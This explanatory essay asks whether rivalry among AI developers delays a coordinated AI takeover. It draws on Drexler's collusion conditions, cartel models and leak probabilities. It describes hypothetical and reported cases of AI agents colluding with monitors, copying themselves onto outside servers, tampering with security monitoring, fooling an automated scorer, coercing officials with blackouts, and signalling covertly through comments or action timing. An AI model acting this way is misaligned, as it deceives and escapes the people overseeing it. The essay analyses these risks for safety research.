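# Does competition between AI providers slow a coordinated AI takeover?

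## What the claim says and where it comes from

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete hard for customers, staff and money. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI think this competition is a safeguard. They argue that if AI systems tried to take power from people, one company's systems would have to contend with those of its rivals, and a joint attempt by all of them would take longer to arrange than an attempt by a single company's systems. Critics reply that the rivals' systems might join in, or that competition speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI by more than it delays a takeover attempt. The disagreement matters in practice because governments have some influence over whether AI development is concentrated in one project or spread across many.

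An AI service provider is a company that trains AI models or sells the work that models do. Providers that train their own models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, are called developers. Most providers build on a developer's model instead of training one, so there are only a few developers among many providers. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system, to pursue a task over many steps. One model can run as thousands of agents at once.

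An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend and would reject. The usual worry, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) examines in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, is that such a system would seek power, even without malice, because power helps with a very wide range of aims. For example, an agent whose job is to make a company grow over five years would do it better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over people's future and people cannot take that control back. A takeover is coordinated when many AI systems act together, by plan or by shared understanding.

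Suppose a country's grid operator uses one developer's agents to balance the supply of electricity and a rival developer's agents to audit them. The balancing agents start giving themselves access that no engineer approved. The auditing agents notice but report no problems, because they too stand to gain from weaker human control. Over some months, both sets of agents copy themselves onto outside servers and do the same in banks and telephone networks. When officials find out and order a shutdown, the agents can black out any region that tries to carry it out, and the officials give in permanently.

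The core of that story, a monitor that approves what it should report, is Carlsmith's own illustration of coordinated power-seeking. Carlsmith counts it as coordination even if the two AIs never exchange a message and each only anticipates what the other will do. In the contrasting case, company A's model goes rogue, people call in company B's model to help stop it, and B's model then goes rogue too, for its own reasons and without helping A's. People could lose control that way as well, but the models would not have coordinated, so the claim about rivalry does not cover it.

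### The claim and its stronger relatives

The coordination delay is the time between the point at which AI systems could take over by acting together and the point at which they succeed. The claim is that this delay would be longer if several rival providers made the most capable AI than if one provider made all of it.

There could be some delay even with a single provider. Carlsmith points out that copies of one model might be "selfish", each wanting power for itself, and would then have to bargain with one another. So the claim requires only that a single provider's AIs would get organised faster than a mixed group.

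The claim that competition slows a takeover is weaker than the claim that competition prevents one, though the two are easily confused. Someone can believe that rivalry would make a coalition take ten years to form and still expect it to form.

Another claim is that rivalry makes takeover less likely. Extra time lowers the odds only if people use it, for example, to find and retrain misaligned systems or to build defences that work without the AIs' cooperation. If they spend the time handing more of the economy over to AIs, the delay may not help. Takeover could even become more likely despite a longer delay if a crowded industry contains more developers who cut corners.

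The broadest claim for competition is that it makes the future better, which depends on much besides takeover. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a leading company that keeps an army of superintelligent workers to itself and outgrows the state, which could happen even if the AI were perfectly obedient. Keeping several companies at the same level would be one guard against this, though the post sees a tension between doing so and reducing the risk of AI takeover. Someone could therefore be right to favour competition as a check on the people who run AI companies, even if it did not slow a coordinated AI takeover.

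The word "rivalry" is also ambiguous. It can mean that companies compete for the same customers, or that AI systems have aims or assigned tasks that set them against each other. Either kind of rivalry can exist without the other. Two companies may undercut each other's prices while renting the same developer's model, so that their AIs are copies, and a single company can have one of its models attack the plans of another. AIs from different developers may not have different aims either, since Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs "trained with similar techniques at different companies" will tend to be aligned or misaligned together.

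A misaligned agent by definition does not share its developer's aims, and it has no obvious reason to care about its developer's market share. Competition between two companies therefore does not automatically make their AIs rivals. Anyone who defends the claim that competition slows a coordinated takeover also needs to show that competing companies produce AI systems that are less able to act together.

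### Arrival date and coordination delay

The arrival date is when AI systems first become capable enough to take over if they acted together. With that in hand,

date of takeover = arrival date + coordination delay.

Competition may change both the arrival date and the delay while the AIs organise, and it postpones takeover only if it adds more to the delay than it takes off the arrival date. Suppose, with invented figures, that under a single provider the arrival date would be 2040 and the AIs would need one year to organise, so that takeover comes in 2041. Now suppose competition triples the delay to three years. If it also brings the arrival date forward to 2036, takeover comes in 2039, two years sooner than under the single provider, even though the claim about the delay is true. If it brings the arrival date forward only to 2039, takeover comes in 2042, a year later than under the single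 provider.

The split is a way to organize the argument. Nobody has measured either term, and the literature does not divide the question quite this way. The closest idea is probably Carlsmith's "global vulnerability condition", in which people stay in charge only because they actively restrict what their AIs can do, because the AIs choose not to seek power, or both. This condition is broader, since it also covers a single AI that could take over alone and AIs that go rogue separately. Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to lead to some version of this condition, and thinks vulnerability to many AIs will be harder to avoid than vulnerability to one.

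The sum is a simplification. The delay may be infinite, if the AIs never manage to combine or never want to, and then there is no takeover date to compute. The two terms also interact, because AIs that are only just capable of a joint takeover may be poor at arranging one. They may improve month by month, so the delay depends partly on how fast AI progresses after the arrival date.

The arrival date depends on how well defended people are as well as on how capable the AIs are. A country that hardened its power stations and laboratories in advance would push the date back. Competition could in principle help with this if it gave defenders better tools, so it could delay the arrival date as well as bring it closer.

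### From one dominant AI to many

The modern discussion starts from a contrast in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter covers a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Another covers "multipolar scenarios", in which no single agent takes over. Bostrom allowed that a multipolar world might arise by itself or that people might aim for it for safety reasons. Which outcome to expect depends largely on timing. As *The Polarity Problem* frames it, an AI that gains power quickly, compared with the lag before the next one appears, could stop any rival from establishing itself.

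Bostrom also wrote of "superpowers", such as hacking or strategic planning. An AI has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. If several developers' AIs are equally brilliant hackers, none of them has the hacking superpower. This is the central idea behind the claim that competition slows a takeover, but the claim is vulnerable if the AIs cooperate, because they can then combine their abilities.

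The argument reached a wide public in December 2015, when OpenAI launched as a non-profit research company. Its founding statement, reproduced in Ariel Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The journalist Steven Levy interviewed the founders, and Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Sam Altman's hope that AI will be available to everyone, instead of there being one entity vastly more powerful than any human. When Levy asked whether this would also arm a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most humans are good and keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. The Kurzweil Library's report of the launch also says that the best defence against misuse is to put AI in as many hands as possible.

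Most of this concerned people using powerful AI to do harm. Altman did mention the possibility that a single dominant AI "goes off the rails" with nothing to counteract it, but the reassurance relied on an analogy with a mostly decent population, so it assumed that most of the AIs would be on the right side. The claim about coordination delay doesn't need that assumption. It holds only that the leading AIs would be slow to coordinate, even if all of them were misaligned.

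Scott Alexander published a sharp reply within a week, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He granted that spreading AI widely makes sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, since the main question is then who controls it. But if progress is sudden or control is hard, he argued, publishing the research lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. Alexander was criticizing open publication, but the worry about pace also applies, less strongly, to companies that compete while keeping their models private.

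### Drexler's world of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a world of many AIs in detail. Drexler argues that real AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks for somebody. If that continues, the result would be a growing stock of services, each perhaps far better than any human at its job and with no aims beyond finishing it. Drexler complains that earlier studies instead modelled advanced AI on a mind, as one agent with its own goals that improves itself and then acts on the world.

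The standard example is a translation system, which would do better work if it understood chemistry, history and human motives, yet would remain a function that turns one string of text into another. Developing new AI services is also a task that AI can do, so the whole stock of services can improve very fast without any one agent rewriting itself. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". It includes agents such as self-driving cars, but in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described them as products of the technology and not its centre.

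Drexler saw only an "extraordinarily weak" case for the common assumption that a system of rational agents would behave like one large agent. There is no standard way to combine the aims of several agents, and game theory describes many situations in which rational agents miss an outcome they would all prefer. A client with several services can also ask one about another, which a client with a single agent cannot do. If one service proposes a plan and a competitor finds flaws in it, the client benefits from their failure to cooperate. Drexler also listed conditions that make collusion hard, and concluded that designers can readily avoid it among question-answering systems.

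That conclusion is stronger than a delay, but it supports the claim less than it first appears to. Drexler's competing "service providers" are AI systems, not companies, and could all run inside one firm. Drexler says explicitly that automated AI research is compatible with a centralised industry as well as a scattered one. The argument also assumes a designer who decides what each system knows and which system judges which, and a market of rival companies has no such designer.

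Drexler thought such a world would still carry risks. Services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and services that feed into one another might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended. The hope was that strong defences would come first. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) explains that by the time someone built a rogue agent, people would already have superhuman services to detect it, plan against it and fight it. Alexander's readers traced part of the idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who had long expected many AIs, with no single one in control. Alexander also doubted that AI would remain limited to services, because agents might be easier to train and more effective. His doubt looks justified, since the leading developers now sell general-purpose agents. Without Drexler's limited, task-bound systems, the argument depends much more on competition itself.

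Opinion today falls roughly into three camps. Some people, following Altman and Drexler, expect rival AIs to check one another, which would make the coordination delay long. Others expect the rivals to ally. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the AIs to strike agreements that leave each at least as well off as fighting would. A third camp thinks the race between developers matters more than whether the AIs check one another or ally, because rivalry may bring the arrival date forward by more time than it adds to the delay.

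## Whether one provider's AIs would need allies

Rivalry can slow a coordinated takeover only if no single provider's AIs could carry one out alone. If the leading developer's agents could overpower people and every other company's AIs, they would have no reason to bargain with outsiders. Coordination would take only as long as those agents needed to organise among themselves, and it would hardly matter whether the other companies' AIs were inclined to fight or to join in.

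Whether one provider's AIs could take over without allies depends partly on their lead over the next-best AIs, since a lead gives them time to act before anyone else is ready. It also depends on how many computers they can run on and which other systems they can reach from those computers. Even an AI that plans better than any other could fail if its rivals run the power stations.

### Attack, defence and lag

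The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who wrote *The Polarity Problem*, reduce the timing to an inequality. Two power-seeking AIs appear, one after the other. Let A be the time the first needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower the second. Let D be the time the second needs to put up a defence, and L the lag between them. The first AI ends up alone if

A < L + D.

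Both AIs also need time to grow enough to attack or defend. The basic version assumes this takes equally long for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose the first AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI, 15 days behind, needs 3 days to prepare a defence. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack. If the lag is instead 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack comes well before the second AI can start on a defence. Allowing for some uncertainty around such figures, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that the probability that the first AI ends up alone is about 0.3% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

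Rougher guesses can also give a minimum probability that the first AI wins, because it wins whenever the lag alone, or the defence time alone, is longer than the attack. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put 91% on the lag being longer than the attack and another 1% on only the defence being longer. That gives the first AI at least a 92% chance of winning. The chance could be higher, since the lag and the defence can together be longer than the attack even when neither is alone. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

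Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attack is quicker than defence, at least in hacking and at low levels of investment. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a piece of software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will succeed. In an experiment at the research group Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so the attack was ready before users were protected. More investment may shift the advantage to the defender, because a defender who can find nearly all the flaws leaves the attacker little to use.

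The inequality somewhat supports the claim about rivalry. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the lag shrinks as more developers try to build such AIs, and a shorter lag makes it harder for the first AI to win alone. But D is the time the second AI needs to defend itself, and that AI may not defend anyone else. The inequality also leaves out human efforts to detect and disable dangerous AIs, which could stop the first AI even if it had no rival.

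### The margin in late 2026

Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. The scale gives 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap in points converts into months of progress like this:

months = 12 × points ÷ 14.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point gap converts to about 4.3 months (12 × 5 ÷ 14). The same conversion gives the following gaps for some other pairs of models.

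| Comparison | Gap in points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) over GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), November 2026 | 5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) over Gemini 4 Argon (Google), autumn 2026 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) over Kimi K3 (Moonshot), July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) over Grok 4.5 (xAI), July 2026 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Anthropic had lost its lead by 17 November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Short leads are normal. Google took the record in March 2025 and again in November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 and 23 days later, respectively.

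The scores are also too imprecise for a difference of a few points to mean much. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which is about five and a half months of progress. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had a score of 166 in September. Its score was 169 by November. Lee also found that the leader depended on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. A takeover would need many skills, and one developer's AIs may not be the best at all of them.

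The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind these companies. People could use these models for defence without the leader's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

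Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI reports an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Eight points would equal almost seven months at the usual rate, but converting points to months is imprecise because scores jump with each release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is probably more relevant to a takeover than the average. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. If the private tests are the better guide, open-weight models are further behind than their headline scores suggest.

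### Unreleased models

These figures cover only models on sale or free to download, and developers use their newest models internally first, sometimes for months. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources did not think these models had yet far surpassed people in virtually every field.

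This doesn't show which company is ahead. If Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back similar improvements, the real margin between them may be about what the public scores show. But if one has made a much bigger jump in private, outsiders could be badly wrong about the margin and not find out until the model is in use. It does mean both are further ahead of everyone else than the published lags suggest, unless the trailing companies are holding back equally strong models.

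A private model can also help its developer pull ahead. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux said the model had made the team productive enough to bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of his company's own product, but it describes the effect people worry about.

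Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model requires safety filters, legal work and training for uses that don't matter to AI research, such as slide design. This work slows a company that wants to reach superintelligence first, and the income from today's models looks small compared with what the company hopes to earn later. Patel proposes that no developer may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the original model for at least 90 days.

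Outside testing may not settle the matter either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation group METR finds that even public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Whether a small lead could become decisive

The argument that a four-month lead could be enough to conquer the world starts from the fact that the same lead gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. This holds even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves over years rather than overnight, provided that a great deal changes during the lead.

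Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company a few months ahead could have "vastly more powerful" AIs than its rivals. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly argues that two months of inside information could be worth far more during an intelligence explosion, when AIs improve AIs very quickly.

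If the index rises 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If progress became ten times faster and the lead stayed at three months, it would equal 35 points, about the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. Nobody knows whether the index would still be meaningful at that speed, but people would surely consider a contest between those two models one-sided.

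A critic of Drexler's world of AI services called a related problem symmetry breaking. Drexler hoped that nobody would try to dominate the world because everyone else would be just as advanced and could punish the attempt. The critic argued that this deterrence could fail if a single advance did not spread. For example, if the United States found much more efficient AI hardware and kept it secret, other countries might steal the software but still lack the machines to run it.

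The usual reply is that advances spread from the leader to its rivals. Rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff, test its products and train their own models on its models' answers. They can also pay to use the leader's model in their own research, and spies can steal it. The index fits this, since no developer has stayed far ahead on it for long.

I think the disagreement depends on whether copying speeds up along with progress. Suppose again that progress becomes ten times faster. If AIs also help rivals copy ten times faster, a three-month lag shrinks to about nine days and the gap stays at 3.5 points. If copying still takes three months, because it depends on hiring people or waiting for a public release, the gap grows to 35 points. The record so far comes from a period when people did most of the research, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the delay might grow or shrink.

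Secrecy would make copying harder, and companies are increasingly keeping their best models in-house. Cotra wants a law requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and Patel's 90-day proposal would have a similar effect. But Patel would let developers make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research, so rivals might not be able to use it for the work that would most help them catch up.

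Stealing the leader's model is the way of catching up that helps least against takeover. If the stolen model is misaligned, the company that runs it has caught up with the leader, but copies of the misaligned model are now running at both companies.

### Computing power and access

Even a much better AI needs computers to run on. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A Chinese developer whose model matched the best American one could therefore run fewer copies. The figures don't show how the American share is divided among companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is the division that matters for a plot by one provider's AIs. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so a company that secured a large part of the newest chips could change its position quickly.

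Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion for the number of AI agents that could soon exist worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models. One provider's share could be an enormous workforce. But cheap agents are not the most capable ones, and having many agents does not by itself give them access to secure sites such as missile bases.

For now, AI agents mostly act through accounts and equipment that customers let them use. If one developer's agents run a country's banks and another's run its telephone network, neither group can shut down both without breaking in or finding help. Drexler observed that taking over the world includes overthrowing the government of China, which would respond to a credible attempt. A single American developer's agents are unlikely to have much authorised access in China.

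An AI that was far enough ahead might not need existing access. Cotra worries that a leading company's AIs could develop weapons that threaten the American military. The best public models look well short of this. In Hong's test on real work at Epoch AI, none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. Such a test can't rule out danger in a narrower field such as hacking, but it counts against today's public models being able to run a takeover and everything after it.

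### Taking over the company first

A group of AIs might get around many of these obstacles by taking control of its own developer. Cotra set out this route in August 2026, after helping to investigate an attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Some of the agents later turned to OpenAI itself, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts. The route has roughly five steps:

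1. Agents set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run on the developer's computers without its knowledge.
2. They tamper with the security and monitoring systems that might find it.
3. People keep supplying computers and training stronger models. The hidden agents draw these models in and try to make them serve the group.
4. The company hands over more of its work, until the AIs control both its operations and the models it develops next.
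5. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on those AIs, which can then seize power by force.

Cotra thought that the best agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Some readers took this as a prediction of a takeover within six months, which is a much stronger claim. The agents in the July attack put their effort into fooling an automated scorer and did not try very hard to hide from people. Cotra was concerned that later agents could try harder to hide.

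The AIs need no ally at another company for the first four steps. They also do not need a large lead over rivals, because the opponents at that stage are the developer's own staff and safeguards.

A rival company could do little about the hidden copies or the tampering because it can't read the developer's internal logs, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep private. It might notice if the agents attacked somebody outside the company, or if the developer was using the rival's model as a monitor. Otherwise, the developer's own employees and any outside inspectors would have to catch the agents.

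Rivals have more influence over the supply of computers, since they can outbid the captured company for chips or win its customers. But they would be hindering a takeover only by accident. If the captured company's AIs worked hard to look useful, it might well win that competition, and investors would then be funding the takeover.

Competition is more likely to interrupt the takeover when later models arrive. Leads change hands often, so the captured company could fall behind before its AIs were ready to seize power. The AIs would then have to catch up, sabotage the new leader or find partners among its AIs, and any of these could take time or expose them. This is probably the strongest reason to think that rivalry would slow this route to takeover, but it depends on the gap between companies staying small.

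The last step would be harder if governments bought AI from several developers. Captured AIs in the army's supply system would not automatically control the weapons, the police or the electricity grid. How much this helps depends on whether these systems can work separately. If all the others need the grid, one provider's agents might only have to control that. Governments may also end up relying on one company anyway. Cotra says that "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", which could happen if the leading developer's AIs are so much better that nothing else can defend against them.

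In the third step, the AIs also face the same problem that people have with them, because they have to make stronger successors share their aims. Someone in an online discussion recalled a tabletop exercise (a role-playing game about the future of AI) in which the AIs were all misaligned and refused to build superintelligences because they did not think they could control the result. If real AIs did the same, the leader's margin might stop growing, and one provider's AIs would be more likely to need allies.

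This is very weak evidence because it is one person's memory of one game, and players in such games can only guess what a misaligned AI would do. In another game the American AI also stopped improving AI, but did so because it wanted power to be held by people it trusted, and it remained willing to sabotage China's progress. One player thought their own exercise was unrealistic because it had started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

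There are also reasons to expect real AIs to go ahead and build a successor. One reply in the discussion was that a machine only slightly smarter than people might solve the control problem that people had failed to solve. Another was that misaligned AIs might reason as developers do now, and decide that if they refuse, some other company's AI will build the successor anyway. On that view, competition would weaken the AIs' reason for holding back.

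## Why a plot across providers is harder to hold together

If no provider's AIs can take over alone, those that try need allies at another company. They have to agree on a plan, stick to it and hide it from people until it is too late to stop. Companies in a cartel, which agree to keep prices high instead of competing, have much the same problems. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when cartels last, and their results are the main theoretical reason to expect a plot across providers to be fragile.

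### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler's conditions for collusion among AIs rest on similar reasoning. Drexler originally listed five conditions and later added communication. The longer list appears in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | there are few AIs | there are many AIs |
| Sensitivity to defectors | the plot works with only some of the AIs | the plot fails unless all of them join |
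| Diversity | the AIs have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | any AI can send information to any other | information flows only through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | the AIs meet repeatedly and see what the others did | each AI decides once and sees little of what the others do |
| Common knowledge | all the AIs know that these conditions hold | the AIs lack shared knowledge of facts that matter to the plot |

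Suppose a bank has one AI write the software that moves its customers' money and other AIs review the code. The first AI hides a back door that would later let AIs take the money. It needs the reviewers to let the back door through.

An AI writing code for a bank needs one accomplice if a single reviewer checks its work. If nine reviewers check it, the AI may need all nine as accomplices, and they would all have to come up with the same excuse if anyone asked. The number of reviewers matters much less if the bank accepts any code that most of them approve, because the AI can then succeed despite four honest reviewers. The bank gets the full benefit of having nine only if a single objection stops the code.

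Copies of an AI would probably be poor reviewers of its work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) singles out two cases where collusion may come naturally because the AIs are likely to share the same goals: copies of one AI, and an AI and its improved successors. A reviewer from another developer has less reason to collude with the AI it reviews, especially if its training rewarded it for finding faults.

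The bank can also limit what the AIs tell one another. Reviewers that can return only a verdict and a line number have little room to bargain with the writer over a share of the money. AIs that review one another's code every day can trade favours and withhold them from any AI that objects, but an AI can't do this if it reviews only one piece of code and remembers nothing afterwards.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A reviewer that wants to help the plot has to work out that the back door is deliberate and that the other reviewers will also keep quiet. If it guesses wrong, it has approved a flaw that another reviewer reports, and the bank will ask why. So a reviewer may report the back door just because it expects another reviewer to.

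Drexler thinks designers would choose most of the conditions that make collusion harder anyway, because competing proposals and critics give better answers, models that stay the same from one task to the next give more stable results, and a system usually needs only the information for its own task. One worry is that very intelligent AIs could deduce from almost no information that others like them exist, and then collude without any contact. Drexler answers that they would also deduce the existence of AIs unlike themselves, including some whose job is to catch them, and would conclude that colluding was too risky. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people could set up any arrangement that much smarter AIs would not get around.

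### When a member gains by cheating

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets out the standard model of a cartel. Companies compete in repeated rounds, and in each round a member either keeps to the high price or undercuts the others. A member that undercuts earns more in that round, but the others notice and the cartel collapses for good.

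Let X be a member's gain per round from cheating, C its gain from colluding and P its gain after the collapse. Its patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of gain in the next round. A member that stays in gets C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C ÷ (1 − δ). A member that cheats gets X once and P in every later round, which adds up to X + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Staying in is at least as good as cheating if

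δ ≥ (X − C) ÷ (X − P).

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for two sellers, and its experiments with AI pricing agents broadly fit it. For example, if a member gains 0.34 from cheating, 0.20 from colluding and 0.08 after the collapse, the threshold is 0.14 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.54. A member with a patience of 0.5 gets 0.40 in total by staying and 0.42 by cheating, so it cheats. With a patience of 0.6, it gets 0.50 by staying and 0.46 by cheating, so it stays.

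More members make cheating more tempting, since each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain. In the simplest version of the model, the members split one prize equally each round, a cheater takes the whole prize for one round, and nobody gets anything after that. With n members, the threshold is 1 − 1/n.

| Members | Patience each member needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
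| 10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.95 |

For AIs that plan a takeover, colluding might mean secretly sharing computing power and covering for one another's mistakes. Cheating might mean telling people about the plot in return for a reward. Competition authorities offer such a reward, called leniency, by not punishing the first company that confesses. The truck maker MAN, for example, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel to which it belonged (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). If a reward raised the gain from cheating in the illustration from 0.34 to 0.50, the patience needed to keep colluding would rise from 0.54 to 0.71. Leniency may work less well on AIs, however, because it relies on the threat of later punishment. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can escape its record if someone copies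 or resets it.

Cheating is also more attractive if the others may not notice. Keppo and colleagues extend the threshold to cover this. In the illustration, the patience needed rises to 0.70 if the other seller has only a 50% chance of detecting the cheating. An AI that passed information to people while appearing to cooperate with the other AIs would be in a similar position.

Frequent contact makes collusion easier, and it can matter more than the number of members. Suppose each AI values a gain a year away at 0.9 of the same gain today. In the simplest model, at most ten AIs can keep colluding if they meet once a year. If they meet every day and see at once who cheated, each values a gain tomorrow at about 0.9997 of the same gain today, and more than 3,000 can keep colluding. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the United States government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion.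 With fewer and larger contracts, each supplier had more to gain by undercutting the others, and the others had to wait longer to retaliate.

Members also have more reason to keep cooperating when the gains grow over time. If the gains grow by 50% each round, the patience that two members need to keep cooperating falls from 0.50 to 0.33. A takeover could be an extreme case, since most of the gain would come at the end.

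The model fits a takeover only loosely, though. A cartel member that cheats makes extra profit for only one round, whereas people might keep rewarding an AI that exposed a plot. If that reward were worth more per round than what the AI would gain from the plot, even the most patient AI would do better to report it.

It is also hard to say how patient an AI would be. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a cartel is harder to hold together if an innovation may soon drive its members out of business. With a 20% chance of this in each round, the threshold of patience that two members need to keep colluding rises from 0.50 to about 0.63. A developer may replace a model within months, which could make the model impatient. But replacement might not have this effect on a model that expects its successors to share its aims.

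### Keeping the plot secret

A plot can fail even if every member has good reason to stay in, because one leak may be enough to expose it. Suppose n independent groups of AIs know about the plot, and each has a probability p of reporting it in a given month. The plot then stays secret for the month with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If each group has a 10% chance of exposing the plot within the month, the probability that all five keep the secret is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The chance of exposure is then 41%, compared with 10% for a single group.

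The gap widens if the plot takes longer to prepare. Over six months, a single group has a 53% chance of keeping the secret, and five groups have about a 4% chance. If people stopped each plot they discovered but changed nothing else, so that the AIs could start again, one group would need about two attempts on average and five groups would need about 24, which would be a very long coordination delay. In practice, people would probably change a lot after discovering a plot, and the AIs might rush or leave some groups out to reduce the risk of exposure.

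*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the same calculation to human conspiracies and includes accidental leaks. Grimes assumes that each person has less than a one in ten million chance of revealing the secret in a given week. Even so, a hoax that needed about 53,000 public health staff to stay silent would have an even chance of being exposed within 171 weeks, or within five weeks if it needed the silence of 2.1 million telecoms employees.

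The formula holds only if the groups are independent, meaning that knowing whether one group stayed silent doesn't help predict whether another will. AI agents shouldn't be counted the way employees are, because ten thousand copies of a model may all make the same choice and so count as one group. Models from different developers could also be alike enough to make the same choice. If all five groups in the example always made the same choice, the chance of keeping the secret for a month would return to 90%.

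### From a designed group to a market

Drexler's argument assumes that someone designs how the AIs work together, but no one designs a market of rival companies. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes an arrangement in which some AIs compete to suggest plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AIs. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate AIs monitor the work and report to people. To refute the view that advanced AIs will always collude, Drexler only has to show that some arrangement like this would prevent collusion, but someone who relies on competition between companies has to show that the market would prevent it.

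Competition between providers creates several independent groups of AIs, though with so few developers there may be five or six at most. A newcomer can still upset a settled arrangement. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands of their own. A new developer's AI might similarly refuse to join a plot with the others.

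Rivalry also produces some diversity, since companies want their products to stand out and keep many of their methods private. But companies also copy one another, and Idowu and colleagues warn that agents running on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same course of action without discussing it. Opposed aims are probably rarer than different ones. The AI critics Drexler describes are assigned to find fault with other AIs' proposals, whereas one developer's shopping agent has no instructions to look for plots among another developer's agents.

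Companies would struggle to stop agents from different developers from communicating. Agents need the open web to book flights or look up error messages, and agents from different developers read and edit the same code repositories. One could leave a message for another in a comment or a file name. Even if a company blocked direct messages, its agents might still signal through the timing or order of their actions. Closing all these channels would also prevent much of the work that customers pay for.

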